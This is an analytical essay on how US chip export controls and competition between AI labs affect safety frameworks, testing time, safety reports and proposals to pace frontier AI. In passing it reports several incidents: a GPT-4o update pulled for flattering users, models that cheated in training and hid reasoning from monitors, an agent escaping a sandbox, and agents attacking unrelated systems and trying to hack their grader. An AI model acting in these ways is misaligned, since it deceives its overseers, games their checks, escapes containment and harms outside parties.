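Substitution could also make a limit on AI development harder to enforce. Inspectors could check compliance by counting chips, since only a few companies can make advanced ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on this, but notes that China's own chip industry complicates it. The more chips China makes for itself, the more an agreement would depend on inspections inside China.

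The controls could also help negotiations, because the United States could offer to relax them in return for limits on both sides. The November 2026 rule came out as Trump was preparing to meet Xi Jinping. An offer to relax the controls is worth less if China no longer wants American chips, and Beijing's limits on buying them suggest its value is already falling.

Researchers also disagree about how long the lead can last. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run, but cites a forecast that Huawei's production capacity will fall from 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain well behind until at least 2030. This decade, the controls will therefore probably reduce China's computing power more than they increase it by spurring domestic chipmaking.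 People who expect very powerful AI within a few years have more reason to value the lead than those who expect it in the 2040s.

### Why the capability gap cannot settle the question

The gap between American and Chinese models has averaged about seven months since 2023. It may have stayed steady because the controls have done little, or because two large effects cancel out.

In the earlier calculation of how a follower learns from a leader, the leader gained 14 points a year, the follower gained 8 from its own research, and the gap settled at 8 points. Suppose that a chip shortage takes 3 points a year from the follower's research, but its efforts to use chips more efficiently add 3. The gap stays at 8, the same as without controls. If the United States then lifted the controls and the follower kept its better methods, the follower would gain 11 points a year from its own research, and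 the gap would shrink to 4.

Comparing the years before and after October 2022 also does little to isolate the effect of the controls, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first rules and gave developers in both countries a new reason to invest.

The rule of November 2026 offers a better test. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If the direct effect is stronger, Chinese developers that rent many chips abroad should fall behind those that mostly use chips in China over the following year. If the induced effect is stronger, the developers renting abroad should move to domestic chips and more efficient methods quickly enough to keep up. Smuggling would blur the comparison, and the government might give the developers renting abroad priority for Huawei's chips.

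That test would measure only the effect on pace. To learn whether developers use a lead to be more cautious, researchers would need to know whether American developers test their models for longer when Chinese developers are further behind. Evidence about how the controls affect the chances of an agreement would have to come from negotiations, for example if Chinese officials offered to accept inspections in exchange for chips, or refused to discuss limits while the controls remained.

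## Whether competition cuts into safety work

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they plan to have in place before releasing a model with those abilities. One such safeguard is a filter that stops a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. The current frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all make some precautions depend on what rivals do.

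### Clauses about competitors

In April 2025, OpenAI added its clause to the *Preparedness Framework*, under which it could require weaker safeguards if another developer built or released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, responded that the race to the bottom was speeding up, according to Fortune (2025).

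The reasoning behind OpenAI's clause is strongest for misuse. Suppose 1,000 criminals want help with hacking, and OpenAI's filter stops them all. If a rival releases an equally capable model with no filter and 950 of them switch to it, OpenAI's filter prevents only 50 attacks but annoys legitimate users as much as before. The reasoning is much weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, because one uncontrolled model does not make a second one harmless. But the clause covers AI that can improve itself as well as weapons and hacking.

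Google routinely applies similar reasoning. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff deciding whether a model's risk of misuse is acceptable consider which similar models are already public. If those models are as capable and have few protections, Google regards the risk added by its own release as probably low. Google does not list this consideration for releasing models that could automate AI research, although it may still accept security that only matches other developers'. Google warned in an earlier version that its adoption of the whole framework might depend on other companies adopting similar rules, but it left this warning out of the 2026 version.

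Anthropic changed its safety policy the most. In the first version, in 2023, the company promised to pause development if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. From October 2024, a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

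Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that some of these recommendations used to be unilateral commitments. Anthropic still commits to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever other companies do.

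For models that could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

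Neither promise applies if the race is close and one competitor is careless. That could easily happen, given how close the leading American companies are. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but does not promise to.

Apart from rivalry, another reason Anthropic gives for the rewrite is that listing specific safeguards for future models had proved too rigid. A company with no competitors could have the same problem.

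Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has no explicit clause about competitors. Its April 2026 revision loosened the rule for models at the highest level of risk, which used to be "Stop" and is now to develop them with mitigations. But it tightened the main test for high-risk models, which used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and is now whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. A model would be unlikely to meet the old test if a rival sold a similar one, but it could meet the new test however many similar models exist.

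None of these companies appears to have announced that it weakened a safeguard because of a competitor. OpenAI's own rules would require it to announce such a change, but Google's would not, so outsiders might never learn that a rival's weak safeguards had influenced a release. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", meaning one in which it would pause while less careful developers continued. Anthropic had therefore changed its promises because of the prospect of careless rivals, before any rival had forced it to choose whether to pause.

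OpenAI has also made some safeguards stricter despite strong competition. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, gave two reasons. One was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the other was early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. The new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), a substantial increase that a company concerned only with speed would have avoided. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI is rewriting its framework, and the competitor clause may change.

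### Time for testing

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2024 that OpenAI's safety staff had nine days to test GPT-4o that May because executives wanted to launch before Google's annual conference. OpenAI launched it one day before the conference opened. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that some testers had less than a week to examine o3.

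GPT-4o is the clearest public case of a rival's plans cutting into testing, because the reported reason for the deadline was Google's event. OpenAI told *The Washington Post* that it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. In its report on the model, published that August, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's ability to persuade people as a medium risk, a level at which its rules then allowed release. The rushed release therefore did not break the company's rules, but the same nine days of testing might have failed to catch a more dangerous model.

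The *Financial Times* did not attribute the deadline for o3 to a particular competitor's launch. Testers also had different amounts of time. The evaluation group METR had an earlier version of the model for three weeks and wrote that it had tested it in a relatively short time. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

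#### Could better tools explain shorter tests?

Automation can greatly shorten some kinds of test. If experts need a month to grade a model's answers to 1,000 questions, a second model might grade them in an afternoon. OpenAI runs automated tests like this on every model its framework covers. It reserves "deep dives", such as laboratory studies with human participants, for cases where its safety group wants more evidence. These are slower and harder to speed up. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

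Companies also release models more often, and each new model usually resembles the last. A company that released six models a year and tested each for three weeks would do 18 weeks of testing, and its testers would start each round knowing a lot about the previous model. Testing too often can also be counterproductive. In 2024 Anthropic changed its full assessments from every three months to every six, saying the shorter interval had led teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones.

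Better tools and competition can both be part of the reason OpenAI tests its models faster. According to The Decoder, the company's automated tests are meant to keep up with faster updates to its models. If competition is helping to speed up those updates, it also adds to the need for faster tests.

Researchers could check whether quicker tests are as good as longer ones by counting the problems that testers miss. But companies can also ignore problems that testers find. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company later admitted that some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but it had released the update anyway because other tests and user trials looked good. Another month of testing might not have changed that decision.

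### Missing and late safety reports

Developers usually publish a report, often called a system card or model card, describing a new model's dangers and how they tested for them. Several have come out well after the model:

| Model | Release | Report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
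| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that the March release was experimental and did not yet need a safety report. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need one because it was not a frontier model. Both explanations depend on definitions the companies choose themselves, and people could use both models as soon as they came out.

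On 8 April 2026, the day it launched its model Muse Spark, Meta announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that it would publish regular safety reports, beginning with one for that model. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 28 April, so Meta may have published it 20 days after the launch or revised an earlier version.

A company can finish its tests before a launch and write them up afterwards, so a late report does not show that testing was late or short. The delay matters mainly because outsiders cannot find mistakes in the testing until people are already using the model. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish such a report by the time they release a new frontier model, so if reports are more punctual from now on, the law may be the reason. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework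 explaining how its practices fit the rules in California and the European Union.

### What employees have said

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI much more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had seen how OpenAI divided its computing power between safety and other work, but he may not have been impartial, since he joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, later that month.

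Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly, and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo expected to lose shares worth about 85% of the family's wealth by refusing, which makes the criticism more credible, although OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, whose work includes warning about reckless companies.

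Both of these criticisms could apply to a company without rivals, because it too might want to sell products quickly. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, blamed competition more directly. He wrote that even if one lab wanted to develop AGI responsibly, others could cut corners to catch up, which would push everyone to speed up. Players in the online race experiment also tended to follow a rival's unsafe choices. Adler was describing the industry as a whole, however, and did not cite a particular test that OpenAI skipped.

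Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, also complained when resigning in February 2026, writing that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. Sharma's resignation letter gave no examples that an outsider could check.

The most recent accounts, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), come from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Researchers described models that cheated to get higher scores in training and hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some thought the companies should stop training new models.

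Employees who work on these models know things that outsiders cannot see, and two dozen sources are harder to dismiss than one disappointed former manager. But the sources were anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many had tested the models. They may have spoken because they had lost an internal argument and hoped publicity would reopen it. The two companies employ thousands of people, and those who agree with management have less reason to speak to a journalist.

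Their main safety concern is that nobody has found a reliable way to control the models, a technical problem that would exist even with only one AI company. Some of them also feared that executives would put profits before safety. That is closer to a claim about competition, but it concerns what executives might do later. When they raised these concerns, the companies were still withholding the models from the public.

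Both companies replied to Mills. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make the model safe. It also said it might slow down even when that was costly, and cited a delay in training a recent model.

There appears to be no published survey of staff at the leading developers on how often competition shortens their safety work. An anonymous survey with a high response rate would show whether the people who speak to journalists are typical of their colleagues.

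### The race to the top

Competition could also make companies more careful if customers, recruits or governments prefer careful ones. Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how it works in recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

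Recruitment could plausibly spread safety practices because a few hundred researchers can make a large difference to an AI company, and many of them care about safety. However, Amodei does not name a practice that spread this way, and Anthropic benefits if people believe its success makes the industry safer. Amodei also concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He acknowledges that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but speeds up AI development.

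Safety frameworks are the best-known practice to spread between companies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind was third in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had one by December 2025. But 16 companies had promised governments at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Those promises probably explain many of the later frameworks better than competition for staff does.

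Companies may copy the clauses that let them lower their safeguards, as well as one another's promises. Anthropic put such a clause in a footnote six months before OpenAI added its own.

In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections against biological weapons for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make one. OpenAI introduced similar protections for ChatGPT Agent in July. The two companies' models were gaining these capabilities at about the same time, so OpenAI might have added the protections even if Anthropic had not.

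A newer example is the embedded evaluator, an outside expert who works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei proposed the idea in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for other companies. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The timing is consistent with a race to the top, but also with government pressure, because a White House accord on superintelligence had encouraged similar steps across the industry.

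#### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies' safety practices, using public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. These are the overall grades from its AI Safety Index for companies in both 2025 editions:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
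| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Z.ai | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |

No company's grade fell in those five months, although competition was intense. The three companies with the strongest models also had the highest grades, so leading in AI development is compatible with doing better than others on safety. All three still did poorly in absolute terms, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of much more powerful AI.

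The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. A company can raise its grade by publishing a policy it already follows, and an unreported cut in testing time would not lower the grade. The institute also campaigns for stronger limits on AI, so it may grade strictly, though that should not affect the ranking much. Money does not fully explain the ranking, since Meta got a D despite enormous capital spending.

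### What companies would do without rivals

To measure the effect of competition, researchers would need to know how careful the same company would have been without rivals. Suppose a company cuts its testing from 26 weeks to three. If automation and impatient investors would have reduced it to ten weeks anyway, competition accounts for seven of the 23 lost weeks. If the company would otherwise have tested for 24 weeks, competition accounts for 21. An observer who sees only the drop from 26 weeks to three can't tell which case is true.

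The error could also be to overstate how much competition reduces safety work. A company with no competitors would have no rival launches to beat, but its customers could not leave for a more careful supplier, and its safety researchers could not threaten to join one. It might never publish a safety framework. OpenAI in 2022 is a poor substitute for such a company, because it already expected competition from Google and others, and its models were much less capable than today's.

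A better comparison would use launches that companies moved to an earlier date because of a rival's surprise release. For each model, researchers would need the planned release date, the planned tests, and the date testers received the final version. They could then see whether a company that launched a week early also cut a week of testing or had already finished its tests. For example, OpenAI reportedly released GPT-5.2 earlier than planned after Gemini 3 came out, but outsiders do not know whether that affected its tests. Embedded evaluators could collect these dates because they work on site and can talk to employees.

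## What happened when companies slowed down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to *Pause Advocacy*, it gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading lab stopped. Google merged its AI divisions the next month to build Gemini, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI in July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so the company may have met the letter's terms for a while, though for its own reasons.

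Nobody slowed down in response to the letter, so the premise that slowing down only lets rivals pass remained untested. Later that year *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a more detailed scheme. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would pause some of its work and notify other developers, who would pause related work until the first developer had suitable precautions in place. No group of labs appears to have adopted the scheme. Individual companies did hold back in 2026, which provides the first evidence of how rivals respond.

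### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic kept its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was so good at hacking. Selected organisations could use it to secure their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing. Most customers waited about two months for a model of the same class, Fable 5, which Anthropic released to everyone on 9 June. Fable 5's safeguards send some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

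Rivals kept releasing models during that time, including OpenAI, which launched GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Anthropic held back one dangerous product but did not slow the rest of its business, and it launched two weaker models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

Mythos's developer probably risked little by waiting two months. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A company with a lead of only a few weeks could lose it by waiting that long.

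The restriction may also have given defenders time to repair software. In October, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity. If the same gap applies to Mythos, defenders had about half a year before anyone could download a model with similar abilities.

### OpenAI's pauses

In August, OpenAI also paused some internal work on its Astra model and delayed the model's wider release because Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself (*OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*, The Straits Times, 2026). Ten days later, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed system meant to contain it.

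The delay to Astra was short. OpenAI had launched it by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that heavy use of the model had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Given that demand, customers had evidently not left for good.

OpenAI says it also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox. It said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI had not visibly fallen behind Anthropic in October, when Epoch AI gave the two companies' best models the same score. But the pause probably came after OpenAI had trained most of what it was selling in October, so any loss would appear in later models.

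Fundraising offers a clearer case of a rival going ahead. *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had ruled out selling shares to the public that year because of safety concerns. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest share offering on record. Anthropic was already preparing its sale, so OpenAI's decision did not cause it. But Anthropic did not have to compete with OpenAI for investors, and it now has more money for chips.

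### Calls to pace the frontier

In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated, verifiable way to pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that in July, 1,134 employees of frontier labs, including Dario Amodei, signed an open letter that urged Washington to back international work on tools for pacing automated AI development.

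*The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026) recounts that some critics asked why the labs did not simply stop. Others thought the signatories were naive about China or wanted rules that would protect their own companies.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

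He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

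Amodei thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models show many of the behaviours that worry researchers, such as deception and cheating. He believes that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of the other three large labs agreed with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei within hours. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Brewster, *'Dario is right'*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the details needed refining but that the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman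 Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Altman also accepted that putting safety first would involve a trade-off.

The companies kept releasing new models. Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to everyone about a month after Hassabis's statement, and OpenAI had moved from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 by November. These launches are only weak evidence that the executives were insincere, since much of the work on the models was probably done before September. But they show that the companies were still competing after four public endorsements.

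### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay announcing three restrictions on Anthropic's work. The company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving later models. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

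Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to safety projects. Anthropic says it has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to 凤凰网's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), a Chinese account of the two companies' announcements. If the work is unfinished in January, Anthropic will extend the delay.

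Amodei called six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The top score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 14 points a year, so a company that made no progress for six weeks would lose about 1.6 points relative to its rivals. That is about half of Anthropic's three-point lead over Google in October. Anthropic is still doing research, so it should lose less.

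Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company had been public for only 11 days, and newly listed shares can move that much for many reasons. Still, a fall would have supported the idea that investors punish companies for slowing down.

#### How rivals have responded

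OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Perplexity suits a shared rule because every lab could calculate it on the same text, but it may miss abilities that a model gains later, when developers train it by trial and error. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what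 would happen to a lab that broke it.

By 5 December no rival appeared to have announced a matching delay or sped up to take advantage of Anthropic's. Five days is too short to draw a conclusion, because a competitor could have changed its training schedule without telling anyone, and the resulting model might not appear for months. The first useful evidence will be whether rivals' next models arrive earlier or later than planned.

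#### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The figure comes from the group's model of AI progress, which estimates how much later AI would reach a given level of ability if companies adopted a particular restriction (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low.

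The effect is small, probably because Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, so the model they start training in January will be better than the one they would have started in November. They mainly lose the help the new model would have given them. If it would have made their research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days would set their research back about two and a half days.

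The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model. Amodei wants a law that would set it at 60 to 90 days to begin with. Lifland gives these median delays:

| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

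The first row assumes that the rule stays in force for the whole period in which AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. The second assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. All of these dates are very uncertain because they depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, which nobody has measured well. If the speedup is smaller than the group assumes, a waiting period would gain less time.

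The estimates also measure only delay. Six weeks could still be valuable if Anthropic uses the time to stop a foreign government from stealing its next model, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise.

#### Can one country slow down enough?

Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Lifland reads Amodei's second essay as implying, though not directly saying, that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. Lifland disagrees. The AI Futures Project thinks researchers would need many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, much longer than the American lead over China.

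A slowdown by American companies alone may struggle to provide even the extra year or two in Amodei's first essay. He puts the American lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. If American companies stopped completely and China continued at its present speed, that lead would be gone in less than two years, and perhaps in less than one.

American companies could slow down for longer if China slowed as well. Export controls, which Amodei wants to keep, could lengthen the American lead, and Chinese developers that learn from American models would have less to learn if American progress slowed. A domestic slowdown might therefore last longer than the lead suggests, but probably not for many years.

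Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under his plan, if the Chinese government seemed determined to race anyway, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would wait longer for its benefits.

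Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. If a year is enough, Lifland's pause would give up benefits for little extra safety, but if the research takes ten, Amodei's plan would run out of time unless China joined it. Both want stronger domestic rules, and the AI Futures Project says it may be good to start with those rules.

### Obstacles to slowing down together

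#### Competition law

Six days after the first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which includes Musk's xAI. They alleged that the executives' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers would have to show that the executives had made an agreement and not just shared an opinion.

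Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

An antitrust exemption broad enough to let rivals agree on training schedules might also help them keep prices high. A law that limited how fast every company could develop AI would avoid much of the problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

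#### Self-interest

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. The company was winning the race when it called for slowing down, and it wanted the government to require its competitors to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already used. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but writes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

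Anthropic's later actions fit this charge less well. It delayed its own training, which gave rivals a chance to catch up, whereas a leader protecting its position would freeze everyone's progress at once. In his second essay, Amodei also opposes weakening companies' liability for harm and would let states pass stricter laws than federal ones. Neither position is convenient for an AI company. But Karpf's larger point does not depend on Amodei's motives. A voluntary restriction lasts only as long as the company wants it to, and Anthropic has rewritten its safety promises before.

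Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises a different objection, that Anthropic's race to the top also encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence. Amodei accepts that a company in second place can still influence others, though less strongly, so Mowshowitz doubts that the extra influence of being first is worth the extra speed.

#### Hidden models

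Outsiders cannot easily tell a real delay from an ordinary gap between training runs. A commenter called Archimedes pointed out under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining several models and be using its chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick.

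Embedded evaluators could settle the question by comparing what the company's chips were doing in November and December with what it had previously planned for them. This matters because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, joint pacing can collapse if a company can hide a new AI model for too long.

Some evidence already suggests that evaluators can measure a company's pace. At Anthropic's invitation, METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, ABC News reports. Repeating that measurement in 2027 would show whether Anthropic had slowed down.

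Karpf doubts that such evaluators can stay independent. If they earn much less than the engineers beside them, many will want jobs at the company, and if the industry pays them as much as its engineers, they will depend on it for their income. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. Amodei's model is the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that those supervisors have power because the government requires them to be there.

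### Steps between governments

The United States and China have taken a first step towards sharing information about AI incidents. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House announced steps to establish a hotline for reporting them. Amodei welcomed the plan in his second essay. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not limit what either side builds, just as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow did not limit nuclear weapons.

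The White House Accord on Super Intelligence concerns the industry more directly. It encouraged steps like embedded evaluators. This encouragement can influence companies that want government contracts or favourable rules, but it is weaker than the legal requirement Amodei is asking for.

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, *The Next Web* reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents.

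The two leading states, the United States and China, did not sign the Call. Google, one of the three leading American developers, did not sign it either, nor did Meta. The Call also sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so OpenAI and Anthropic could keep every promise in it and still develop new models as fast as they can.
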